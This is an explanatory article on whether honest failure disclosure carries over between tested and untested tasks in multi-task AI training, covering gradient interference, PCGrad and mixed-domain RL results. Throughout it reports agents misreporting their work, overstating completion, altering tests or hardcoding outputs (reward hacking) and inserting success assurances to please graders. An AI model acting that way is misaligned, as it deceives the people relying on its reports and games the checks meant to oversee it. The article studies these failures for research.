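# Transfer of Safety-Relevant Behaviour from Evaluated to Unevaluated Tasks in Multi-Task AI Training

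## What it means for safe behaviour to carry over between tasks

AI developers train one model on many kinds of task but test its behaviour well on only some of them. Transfer of safety-relevant behaviour is how training on one kind of task affects the model's honesty, respect for permissions and refusal to cause harm on another. For tasks that nobody tests properly, developers have to rely mostly on transfer to judge how the model will behave.

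A developer might train a language model on coding and research tasks together. In the coding tasks, the model edits programs and automatic tests run the result. In the research tasks, it carries out experiments and writes reports about them. After each coding task, the developer also compares the model's closing summary with the test log. A summary that claims success when the log shows failed tests is easy to spot, so the developer can count such cases and penalise them. Omissions in research reports are harder to detect because the evidence is scattered over hundreds of files, and someone reading the report can't tell a failed experiment that the model left out from one that never took place. The developer therefore has a good estimate of how often the model discloses its failures in coding tasks, but little information about how often it does so in research reports.

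Both halves of this example are plausible. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, which are language models that act through tools over several steps. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. For research tasks, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an integrity audit conducted by a language model.

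### How one model comes to learn both jobs

A current model typically goes through four stages of training, and its developers choose a mixture at each of them.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text over an enormous corpus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this corpus for Beam, a model whose parameters the company Reflection has made public. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), of which about 35% were English web pages, 35% code, 24% scientific and technical text, and most of the rest web pages in other languages. Reflection chose these shares, and the training run went through the code 2.3 times on average but used only part of the multilingual text.

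In midtraining, developers continue training the model on documents they pick for particular skills. For Beam, these were worked problems, software repositories and terminal sessions, then very long texts. In trials, the long-text data raised scores on long-text tests but often lowered scores on other tests. Reflection therefore tried different proportions and settled on 50% natural long texts, 15% synthetic ones and 35% material from the earlier stages.

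The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA model, lists about 3.7 million examples for mathematics (excluding proofs), 370,000 for terminal work and 135,000 for safety. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes a smaller model in the same family, lists safety prompts on harmful content, tricks for getting round refusals, demographic bias, copyright, and instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. Most of these are requests that a model should turn down or handle with care, which is a different kind of problem from a research report with a missing experiment.

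In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and training makes the attempts that earn more reward more likely. Each task has an environment, which provides the tools and a way to score the attempt. NVIDIA trained the Super model on 21 environments. It trained Ultra in a single stage on all its environments, which covered software engineering, office work, search, safety and chat, among other areas.

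Joint training, in the plain sense, updates one model on a mixture of tasks. Developers also train separate experts and then combine them. Reflection trained an "agentic" expert and an alignment expert, then had one model learn from both. *K2-Horizon* (2026) also trained experts for separate domains and merged their weights, partly so that different teams could tune their own expert on their own cluster and partly because RL on a mixture brings its own algorithmic problems. *Maco-RL* (2026) instead trains directly on mixed agent tasks. With RL alone, it brought Qwen3.5-27B to roughly the level of the later Qwen3.8-27B on five agent benchmarks. The choice matters for transfer because, in a pipeline like Beam's, the alignment expert's RL and the coding expert's RL do not act on the same parameters until the merge, so any effect of one on the other has to come from the merge.

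### Evaluated and unevaluated tasks

An evaluated task is a kind of task on which someone has measured the model's behaviour with a test that can detect the failure in question. An unevaluated task is one the model is trained on or used for, but on which its behaviour has been measured poorly or not at all.

The words "the failure in question" matter here because the same task can be evaluated for one failure and unevaluated for another. Automatic tests for code measure whether the code works, not whether the model's summary is honest. Passing them does not even establish that the solution is genuine, since, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* points out, a model may alter the tests or write the expected outputs straight into the program. Exploiting a faulty score in this way is called reward hacking. Reflection therefore added a grader, a model that scores another model's output, to look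 for reward hacking in attempts that had passed their tests, and gave flagged attempts no credit for correctness. But the grader received only the final code change, so it could not have caught a misleading closing message attached to sound code. In the running example, coding counts as an evaluated task only because the developer also compares summaries with logs.

A rising reward measures improvement only within the training environment. *MidTool* (2026) compared models with and without midtraining on tool use, at 4 and 8 billion parameters. Late in RL, the two groups received nearly the same reward, but the midtrained models still scored higher on benchmarks outside the environment. This result concerns skill, which is usually easier to measure than honesty.

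Some tasks go unevaluated because there is no agreed right answer or no agreed judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had 30 of the agent-written papers regraded using a different model and different surrounding software, twice as many passed. A program that checks only whether a paper's numbers appear in the agent's files also does badly. In a hand-labelled sample, about four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear there but belonged to another experiment, metric or run, and such a program accepts 87–95% of such errors.

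Expert time is another reason. Hand-labelling 256 numerical claims from 18 papers took a lot of reading, but that sample is very small compared with the output of a training run. The study's automatic checker is precise, but it certified about a quarter of the claims and left the rest for human review.

Tasks also differ in duration, and a model's behaviour can change during a long one. Half of Beam's attempts in RL finished within about 12 minutes, but in about one training step out of five, at least one attempt had taken more than six hours. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes Anthropic's Opus 4.6 stopping early on large jobs and overstating what it had finished. This typically happened after some 500,000 to 700,000 tokens of work, a point that a short test would never reach.

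Developers also don't foresee some uses, or at least don't build tests for them. The Redwood researcher was running models for long stretches without supervision, on hard tasks unlike ordinary software work. He found them much less well behaved than Anthropic's published assessments had led him to expect. He attributed part of the gap to his unusual usage and part to the company's overfitting to its own metrics. This is one person's experience with two models, on tasks that he thinks elicit their worst behaviour. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the specific problems would shrink greatly within a year.

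### Skill and conduct

Skill is how well a model does a task, and conduct is whether it does the task honestly, within its permissions and without causing harm. A model can easily have one without the other, though people conflate them because a good employee tends to have both. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and a successful one inaccurately. In one of their cases, a user asked an agent to repair a database that was missing its tables. The agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist before anything tried to read them. But the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run, which the user discovered only after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

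*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gives a usable list of what would count as dishonest conduct in a research report: claims that can't be traced to code that ran, concealed negative results, omitted limitations that invalidate the finding, and counterevidence that the agent acknowledges during the analysis but ignores in the conclusions. A report can have all of these faults and still be fluent, original and technically competent.

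A model can become more skilled at a new task without behaving any better. Beam's RL included no search or browsing tasks until 83% of the way through the run, yet its score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, rose from 50.1 (at 27% of the run) to 57.9. Something it learned from mathematics, science and code therefore helped it search, but Reflection had no parallel run without that training, so the exact cause is unknown. The score measures correct answers, so it would have risen just as much if the model had begun to cite pages it had not opened.

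In the opposite case, a model's conduct improves on a new task although its skill does not. This is easier to describe than to document. Training on honest coding summaries might lead a model that is no better at chemistry than before to write, at the end of a chemistry report, that three of its five experiments failed and that it does not know why. Some observations from Redwood Research suggest that the model can often already notice such gaps but lacks the habit of mentioning them unasked. After leaving part of a large task undone and claiming to have finished, the model would typically admit the omission at once when the user asked whether it had followed the full instructions.

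### Positive transfer and interference

The usual way to measure this comes from research on multi-task learning. Caruana (1993) used the term in *Multitask Learning*, but the field treats the fuller account of the same title, Caruana (1997), as its starting point. Multi-task learning trains one network on several related tasks in parallel, with a shared internal layer, so that features learned for one task are available to the others.

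To see whether this helps, compare the score on a task after joint training with the score after training on that task alone:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{joint}} - S_{\text{alone}}$$

If $\Delta$ is above zero there is positive transfer. If it is below zero there is interference, or negative transfer.

Caruana's own experiment is a clean case because the joint and single-task networks trained on exactly the same simulated images of a road. The joint network, which was small, predicted the steering direction and eight other things, such as the position of the road's edges and the number of lanes, while each single-task network predicted only one. The best single-task network had a steering error of 0.069, and the joint network had 0.058. (Lower is better here, so the sign of $\Delta$ flips.) Joint training raised the error for the brightness of the strip beside the road from 0.037 to 0.038, which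 is interference, though the difference is too small to be statistically reliable.

The same subtraction works for conduct, provided that someone has a score for it. Here are invented figures for the running example, all out of 100, where "alone" means a model trained only on the task in that row:

| Measure | Alone | Joint | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: tasks solved | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Coding: failures disclosed | 90 | 91 | +1 |
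| Reports: quality | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Reports: failures disclosed | 70 | 55 | −15 |

Joint training has improved the model on every measure the developer can easily take. The only loss is in the last row, which contains data the developer does not have.

The comparison is also less clean for language models than it was for Caruana. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with RL on four domains, separately and then as a mixture. The mixture did clearly worse in mathematics, chat and instruction following, and slightly worse in code. This is interference by the definition, but it can have different causes. The tasks' gradients may push the shared parameters in conflicting directions, or each task may simply get a smaller share of the training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the second problem, in which each domain contributes fewer examples to a training batch as the number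 of environments grows, weakening its training signal. If the model never trained on a task, there is no "alone" score, and the natural comparison is with the same model before the training in question, as in Beam's search result.

### Four possible results on an unevaluated task

Suppose the model disclosed 40% of failed experiments in its reports before the joint RL, and RL then raises its disclosure rate in coding to 95%. There are four possible outcomes for the disclosure rate in its reports.

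The behaviour may carry over, so that disclosure in the reports also rises, perhaps to 80. This would require the model to have learned something more general than making its summary match a test log. A little indirect evidence suggests that a model's behaviour is correlated across tasks. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, suggests that a general propensity to bluff may produce correlated rates of bad behaviours, such as gaming a long coding task and giving overconfident answers about a command-line tool that does not exist. It also says that the developer's priorities could be the common cause, in which case improving one behaviour would not necessarily improve the other.

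The behaviour may instead fail to carry over to the reports, where disclosure stays at about 40 because the model learned a habit specific to coding. Disclosure has not got worse, but anyone who takes the 95 to describe the model in general will trust the reports more than before without good reason.

Other training may also weaken it, so that it drops to 25. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar effect in a company's in-house model. When its developers combined several kinds of reward in one RL run, the model improved on the other rewards but followed strict instructions less closely. Following instructions is partly a skill, so the parallel with honesty is loose. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests for this kind of weakening by teaching safety in midtraining, then fine-tuning the model on 9,000 examples with no safety content and checking whether the safe behaviour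 persists.

In the worst case, a harmful habit replaces the safe behaviour. The model now presents failed experiments as successes, because the grader for the reports gives higher marks to tidy results. Yang and colleagues cite a similar effect of grading in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to predict a software tool's output learned to insert assurances of success, which raised its marks without improving its accuracy. The Redwood essay suggests, as a guess, that much of the overselling it describes has a similar origin in RL on tasks that are hard to check.

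A disclosure rate of 25 is equally consistent with a weakened habit and a harmful one. To tell them apart, the developer has to count false claims of success separately from silences and compare both counts with those from before the joint training. The two problems also need different remedies. If the model merely lacks the honest habit, adding reports that candidly describe failure to the training data may supply it. But if the grader rewards false claims of success, it will keep counteracting those examples until someone fixes it.

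## How an update for one task changes performance on another

Training a model on code can change the research reports it writes because the model uses the same parameters for both tasks. These parameters are the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, and training on one task changes them for every other task.

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that is high when the model does a task badly and low when it does it well. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss is high when the model gives the example response a low probability. In RL, it is roughly the average reward with a minus sign in front, so lowering the loss means earning more reward. The gradient of a loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased. To reduce the loss, training moves each parameter a little way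 against its entry, so a step on task A is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g_A$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $g_A$ is the gradient of task A's loss, and $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number that the developer chooses.

### The effect on task B

When the parameters change slightly, the loss on task B changes by approximately the sum, over all parameters, of B's gradient entry times the change in that parameter. A step on task A changes the parameters by $-\eta\, g_A$, which gives

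$$L_B(\theta - \eta\, g_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on A also lowers the loss on B, which is positive transfer. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on B, which is interference. This holds for any behaviour that A's reward reinforces, including shortcuts.

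Suppose a model has only two parameters and takes one gradient descent step on task A, with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$. If the gradient of A's loss is $g_A = (2, 1)$, the step lowers that loss by about $0.1 \times (2^2 + 1^2) = 0.5$. The change in task B's loss depends on the dot product of $g_A$ and $g_B$, the gradient of B's loss. If $g_B = (1, -1)$, the dot product is $2 - 1 = 1$, and the loss on B falls by about 0.1. If $g_B = (-1, 1)$, the dot product is $-2 + 1 = -1$, and the loss on B rises by about 0.1.

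Researchers often divide the dot product by the product of the two gradients' lengths to get the cosine similarity. This ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles, or orthogonal) to −1 (opposite directions). It shows how closely the gradients' directions match, but not how strongly an update for one task affects the other, because that also depends on the lengths.

The formula is symmetric, so an equally sized step on B would have the same effect on A. But the effects of whole training runs are often unequal, which a single dot product at the start of training can't explain. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RL on chat and mathematics in both orders. Training on mathematics after chat sharply reduced the chat score, while training on chat after mathematics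 reduced the mathematics score less.

### When the approximation fails

The formula is a linear approximation, so it leaves out the curvature of B's loss. The next term in the expansion, $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g_A^{\top} H_B\, g_A$, includes this curvature through the matrix $H_B$ (the Hessian). If the curvature is 4 in every direction in the favourable case above, this term is $0.5 \times 0.01 \times 5 \times 4 = 0.1$, which cancels the predicted improvement. With a step a tenth as long, the predicted improvement is 0.01 and the curvature term is only 0.001. Smaller steps therefore make the formula more accurate for each update, but a training run has thousands of updates and the gradients change along the way.

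Later training can harm performance on a task the model has already mastered, even when the first-order formula predicts almost no harm. The formula predicts this because the mastered task's gradient is close to zero, and so is its dot product with any other gradient. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score was 66.49 after the mathematics stage and 57.66 at the end of training. In a separate joint run, the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed nearly orthogonal throughout, so conflict between gradients across the whole model doesn't explain this kind of damage.

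Ding and colleagues attribute the loss of mathematics accuracy after training on question answering to the two tasks changing mostly different neurons but using many of the same ones. Among the most heavily changed tenth of neurons, the overlap between any two domains was below 0.19 (identical sets would score 1). Among the most active tenth, mathematics and question answering overlapped at 0.515. A small change made for one task can therefore harm the other if it is in a direction to which the other task's loss is sensitive. When the researchers reversed a selected 9.8% of the changes, the model regained 57.4% of the mathematics accuracy it had lost. Briefly training on mathematics again brought the score back to 66.04, so the later stages had mostly displaced the skill without erasing it.

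*One Step, One Lead* tested the first-order diagnosis more directly. Each run made one update for mathematics and then one for chat, and measured whether the chat update raised the loss on other mathematics problems. (The appendix counts 32 such runs, the introduction 16.) More conflict between the initial gradients was weakly associated with less damage (correlation −0.19), whereas a useful warning signal would be associated with more. A better indicator was how far the chat update reversed the changes that the mathematics update had made to the probabilities of particular tokens. Its correlation with damage was 0.40, with a wide 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.69. The gradients covered only 2.5% of the model's parameters, so the full gradient might give a better result.

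This limitation matters because near-zero cosines are common in language models. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), the cosine averaged −0.01 over 60 pairs of tasks from different domains in a 4-billion-parameter language model, although all the measured pairs in a vision-language model had positive cosines. The cosines also depend on the training method. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared the total parameter changes from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on different reasoning tasks. With RL, the cosines between tasks averaged around 0.00001. With supervised fine-tuning, they ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1 in absolute value, and some were negative.

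Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to GRPO, the RL algorithm that most of these studies use. GRPO has the model make several attempts at each prompt and scores each attempt relative to the group's average. These relative scores add up to zero, so whatever the attempts' gradients have in common cancels out, leaving less to interfere with another task. But orthogonality can't fully explain the results even here. On their own, the near-zero cosines would imply almost no transfer in either direction, yet RL on mathematics alone raised this model's science score by 7.6 points.

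### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), a method that changes the gradients before the model takes a step. The paper defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Joint training can still work when gradients conflict. In the unfavourable example, adding $g_A = (2, 1)$ to $g_B = (-1, 1)$ gives $(1, 2)$, and a step along this sum lowers A's loss by 0.4 and B's by 0.1. Conflict causes problems when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the losses curve strongly. The longer gradient then dominates the sum, and the step helps the longer gradient's task less, and harms the other task more, than the first-order formula predicts.

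PCGrad proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each task's loss separately.
2. Compare task A's gradient with that of each other task, in random order. If the dot product is zero or positive, leave A's gradient alone.
3. If the dot product is negative, remove the part of A's gradient that points against the other task:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\, g_B$$

4. Treat every other task's gradient in the same way, add up the results and take the step.

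In the example, $g_A \cdot g_B = -1$ and $\|g_B\|^2 = 2$, so PCGrad adds half of $(-1, 1)$ to $(2, 1)$ and obtains $(1.5, 1.5)$. Its dot product with $g_B$ is zero, so A's contribution no longer raises B's loss to first order. On its own, the altered gradient lowers A's loss by 0.45 instead of 0.5. The same operation turns $g_B$ into $(-0.6, 1.2)$. The combined update uses their sum, $(0.9, 2.7)$, and lowers A's loss by 0.45 and B's by 0.18.

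The PCGrad update, $(0.9, 2.7)$, improves both tasks more than the plain sum does, but partly because the step is longer. It equals $1.2\, g_A + 1.5\, g_B$. With two tasks, then, PCGrad is a weighted sum whose weights change from step to step, and when the gradients conflict, the shorter one gets the larger increase in weight.

If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the projection reduces both to zero and training stalls, possibly before it reaches the best solution. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. *MCPDisCo* (2026) applies the projection to two components of the reward for tool-using agents and states that it does not guarantee improvement over steps of finite size.

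### Measuring task affinity

Developers can also measure the effect of one task on another directly. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, record the loss on task B, make a trial step for task A on the shared parameters, and compute B's loss again on the same examples. Their measure of affinity is

$$Z_{A \to B} = 1 - \frac{L_B \text{ after the step on A}}{L_B \text{ before the step on A}}$$

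If B's loss goes from 2.0 to 1.9, the affinity is 0.05. If it goes to 2.1, the affinity is −0.05. Because the loss is recomputed after the step, the measure includes the effect of curvature over that step. Affinity can also differ by direction, so A may help B more than B helps A.

Fifty and colleagues average the affinities over a training run and divide the tasks among several networks, so that each task trains alongside those that help it most. On a large set of vision tasks, this gave a 10.0% lower test loss than training all the tasks together. However, a high affinity does not guarantee a good result after full training, and in some simple counter-examples a task ends up worse off with the higher-affinity partner. The proof that the method chooses well assumes convex (bowl-shaped) losses and gradients of equal length.

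*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its method chooses which domain to train on next based on the cosines between domains' gradients and a measure of how much the model is still learning.

### Mixture weights and limited capacity

The simplest way to protect a task is to give it more weight. Joint training usually minimises a weighted sum, $w_A L_A + w_B L_B$, and the share of examples from each task can serve as its weight. In the unfavourable example, with weights that add up to 1, the loss on B changes by about $-0.1 \times (2w_B - w_A)$, so it falls only if B has more than a third of the weight. If B has zero weight, the update does nothing to offset the harm from A.

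Choosing the right task weights can't remove every trade-off. Tasks share the model's limited capacity, so beyond some point one task can improve only at the expense of another. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) measured this trade-off in models that translate from English into French and Chinese, by varying French's share of the examples from 10% to 90%. Increasing one language's share somewhat reduced accuracy on the other. Making the model up to four times as deep improved the trade-off across the whole range.

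Language models trained with RL show a similar limit. When Cai and colleagues trained on mixtures of mathematics and chat, adding more mathematics data improved performance on mathematics, but even a mixture with 90% mathematics did worse on that task than training on mathematics alone. By contrast, *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found little interference in RL across five domains, and clear benefits among the domains that depend on reasoning.

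### Do specialised optimisers beat a weighted sum?

Yu and colleagues reported large gains from PCGrad, including an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task RL. Two studies from 2022 suggest that much of the apparent advantage of such methods came from comparing them with weak baselines.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared specialised optimisers with minimising a plain, equally weighted sum of the task losses, on image tasks and an RL benchmark. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum, which was used with standard techniques against overfitting and instability. Kurin and colleagues think the specialised methods may work largely by reducing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less compute.

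Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In the French and Chinese experiments, PCGrad and four other methods all gave results on the same trade-off curve as ordinary weighting. For most of these methods, the weights barely changed during training, so the methods were in effect choosing a fixed mixture. Tuning the learning rate on a coarse grid also produced six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so a new method can easily seem better if its competitor is given a poor learning rate.

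This is strong evidence against assuming that projection helps, but the translation models had fewer than 200 million parameters and learned from fixed examples. More recent results on language models trained with RL are mixed. Cai and colleagues apply the projection separately within each module of the network and report average gains over standard mixing of 4.3 points for a Llama model and 4.5 for a Qwen model. *One Step, One Lead*, which proposes a competing method, retested this version of projection on two other models. The larger model's average score rose from 0.430 to 0.456, but the smaller model's fell from 0.351 to 0.327, and its code score fell from 0.212 to 0.088.

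On that smaller model, ordinary training with a small penalty for drifting from a reference model scored 0.370, almost as high as the paper's method (0.374). Kurin and colleagues would have predicted this result. On the larger model, however, the penalty barely helped, while the paper's method reached 0.482. It is still unclear whether a thorough search over mixture weights would have closed that gap.

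### Unequal gradients in RL

One task can influence training more than another even when both supply the same number of examples. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used RL to train models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on equal numbers of examples from each task. The squared length of the gradient for code was up to 15 times that for mathematics problems. In a second mixture, containing only mathematics, the squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder problems. A 33-fold difference in squared length means the gradient is about 5.7 times as long, as though arithmetic had a learning rate 5.7 times higher.

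Code and arithmetic had large gradients, but code had some of the smallest improvements in reward, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. The large gradients therefore did not come from the tasks with the most left to learn, which might have made them acceptable. Wu and colleagues tried drawing more examples from the tasks with larger gradients, but this brought no consistent benefit and often lowered the average score. Rewards and response lengths did not explain the differences in gradient size either.

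By the first-order formula, a gradient 5.7 times as long has 5.7 times the side effect on any other behaviour at a given angle. This includes behaviour outside the tasks in the mixture, even if nobody is tracking it.

Reweighting the tasks might correct the imbalance, but *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) points out that the GRPO loss is a poor basis for setting the weights. If every attempt at a task earns the same reward, all the relative scores are zero, so the loss does not distinguish complete failure from complete success. The method therefore sets its weights from the actual reward on each task, which requires a trustworthy measure of reward for every task it is meant to protect.

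### Conduct that has no loss

All of these methods require a loss for task B, so none of them can directly protect behaviour that nobody measures. PCGrad uses the gradient of B's loss, an affinity score compares B's loss before and after a step, and a mixture weight multiplies a task's loss.

In the running example, that conduct is disclosure in reports. The developer could in principle define a loss for it, such as the share of failed experiments that a report leaves out, but can't compute that loss during training.

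Suppose the gradient for coding is $(2, 1)$ and the gradient for report quality is $(1, -1)$. Their dot product is positive, so PCGrad removes nothing, and the joint step uses their sum, $(3, 0)$. Suppose also that the grader gives higher scores to reports with tidy results, so that the gradient for disclosure is $(-1, 1)$, the opposite of the quality gradient. With $\eta = 0.1$, the coding loss falls by 0.6 and the quality loss by 0.3, while the unmeasured disclosure loss rises by 0.3.

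Changing the mixture doesn't solve the problem, because more weight on reports makes disclosure worse and dropping reports still leaves the increase of 0.1 from coding. If the developer had the disclosure gradient, projection would turn the coding gradient into $(1.5, 1.5)$ and reduce the quality gradient to zero. In this extreme case, the grader rewards only changes that harm disclosure, so solving the problem requires a better grader.

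The developer could use disclosure in coding summaries as a substitute, since it already measures that. Adding it to the training mixture would improve disclosure in reports if the gradients for the two behaviours pointed in roughly the same direction. The developer can't check this, because it doesn't have the gradient for disclosure in reports.

Taking smaller steps or penalizing drift from the starting model limits side effects without requiring a separate loss function for each task. To first order, a gradient step on coding with learning rate $\eta$ changes the disclosure loss by at most $\eta$ times the product of the two gradients' lengths. However, both methods also limit improvements, so if the model failed to disclose 60% of its failed experiments before training, they help preserve that habit.

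The developer can also roughly measure disclosure by having people check a sample of reports by hand. With independent samples of 200 failed experiments before training and 200 after it, and a disclosure rate near 40%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a drop of 15 points over a whole stage of training, but far too imprecise to measure the effects of single updates that PCGrad and affinity scores rely on.

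## What mixed training does to the skills of language models and agents

Researchers know far more about how skills transfer between tasks than about how disclosure does, because most skills have benchmarks. The results on skills give a baseline for judging how well safe behaviour transfers, although it could transfer better or worse than skills do.

The usual experimental design comes from instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. In 2021, the developers of two models, FLAN and T0, sorted existing datasets by type of task and kept whole types out of training. For example, they tested whether a model could judge if one sentence follows from another after training it on no datasets of that type. This is a stricter test than holding back a few examples of a familiar task, and both models still improved on the held-out types. *Omni-Thinker* (Li,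 Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites T0 as early evidence that training on many tasks helps with new ones, but adds that purely supervised training often encourages memorisation. Recent work on the question mostly uses RL.

### Joint training compared with training on one domain

*Omni-Thinker* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, on coding, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. Programs scored the answers in the first three domains, and a language model judged the writing. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained the base version of that model, which had not had instruction tuning, on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base and used 5,000 examples per domain. *To Mix or To Merge* also started from Qwen3-4B-Base, but fine-tuned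 it on 14 million examples before applying RL in five domains.

The table compares RL on one domain with RL on the mixture. The last column, $\Delta$, is the difference between the joint and single-domain scores, calculated before rounding.

| Study | Domain tested | Alone | Joint | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Omni-Thinker* | Mathematics | 56.9 | 54.8 | −2.1 |
| | General questions | 51.3 | 48.8 | −2.5 |
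| | Code | 36.1 | 32.1 | −4.0 |
| | Creative writing | 78.3 | 83.0 | +4.7 |
| Li, Pan and colleagues | Mathematics | 47.5 | 49.8 | +2.3 |
| | Code | 74.0 | 73.6 | −0.3 |
| | Puzzles | 62.0 | 49.7 | −12.3 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Mathematics | 82.8 | 80.4 | −2.3 |
| | Science | 38.3 | 40.0 | +1.7 |
| | Logic | 88.1 | 95.4 | +7.2 |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.7 | 81.2 | +3.5 |
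| | Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | 65.0 | 63.2 | −1.8 |
| | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 53.8 | 53.6 | −0.2 |
| | Instruction following (IFEval) | 90.9 | 93.5 | +2.6 |
| | Tool use (BFCL v3) | 59.1 | 60.7 | +1.6 |

(The joint score for code in Li, Pan and colleagues' study follows from the other averages they report.)

Code is the only domain where scores move in the same direction in every study. They fall, by amounts ranging from negligible to four points. Mathematics scores rise in two studies and fall in the other two. In *Omni-Thinker*, the joint model did slightly worse at mathematics than the model before any RL, which scored 55.5.

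Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, give the most favourable account of mixing. They trained Qwen2.5 base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and "simulation" (predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it). Each single-domain run used 3,000 examples, and the joint run pooled all 18,000. The jointly trained model generally matched, and sometimes beat, the model trained only on the domain being tested.

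Two features of this comparison favour the mixture. The joint run had six times as many examples, so any help from other domains came with extra training. Cheng and colleagues also picked each run's checkpoint by its average score over 13 tasks, so the one chosen for the mathematics-only model was not necessarily its best at mathematics. *To Mix or To Merge* trained its joint model for 1,000 steps, compared with 400 for each single-domain model. These comparisons are reasonable for a developer who wants one general model, but they don't isolate the effect of mixing.

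The kind of reward may explain some of the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues and *To Mix or To Merge* used only tasks with checkable answers and saw little interference. *Omni-Thinker* and *One Step, One Lead* included open-ended writing or chat, and several of their domains did worse. But the kind of reward can't be the whole explanation, because the puzzles that lost 12 points in Li, Pan and colleagues' mixture also had checkable answers.

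A mixture's effect on a task outside it can also be very different from the effects of its parts. Before RL, Li, Pan and colleagues' model scored 67.5 on code. Training on mathematics alone lowered this to 64.2 and training on puzzles alone raised it to 71.4, but training on both lowered it to 44.9. Adding code to the mixture prevented the collapse, but developers can use this remedy only if they know that code needs protecting.

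### How much of the gain is real

A model can score better on a new task simply because it has learned to finish with an answer that the scoring program can read. Yang, Wang and colleagues' results show a clear sign of this on GPQA, a science benchmark with four options per question. Guessing would score about 25%, but the model started at around 10%. Training on mathematics raised its score by 9 points and training on logic raised it by 13, so both trained models still scored below guessing. These gains look more like learning to give usable answers than learning science.

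Li, Pan and colleagues tested the effect of format directly by changing the template around each question. Their instruct model, trained on puzzles, scored 73.2 on a mathematics benchmark with the template used in training and 1.8 with a different one. Its mathematical ability can't have differed that much between the two tests.

If some of the apparent transfer comes from learning the answer format, it should shrink when training starts from a model that already answers in the right format. *CARE-RL* (2026) used Qwen3-4B, an already post-trained model. RL on mathematics raised its mathematics score from 53.5 to 61.7, while its chat score fell from 37.9 to 37.0 and its instruction-following score from 28.7 to 27.6. Similarly, in *Omni-Thinker*, training on mathematics left the code score almost unchanged and lowered the score on general questions from 41.5 to 37.9. In one contrary result,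 from Li, Pan and colleagues, training on code helped the instruct model on four of five benchmarks in other domains but harmed the base model on four of the five.

Tests outside all the training domains are a better guide to what a developer can expect on an unevaluated task. Cheng and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter model on their full set of 92,000 examples. It averaged 43.3 over 17 benchmarks, almost 8 points more than the best comparable model. Two of those benchmarks fell outside the six training domains, and the model led on neither. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 35.8 and another model scored 39.6. The 32-billion-parameter version led on both, but by only 0.2 points on IFEval.

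### Does mathematical training help with everything else?

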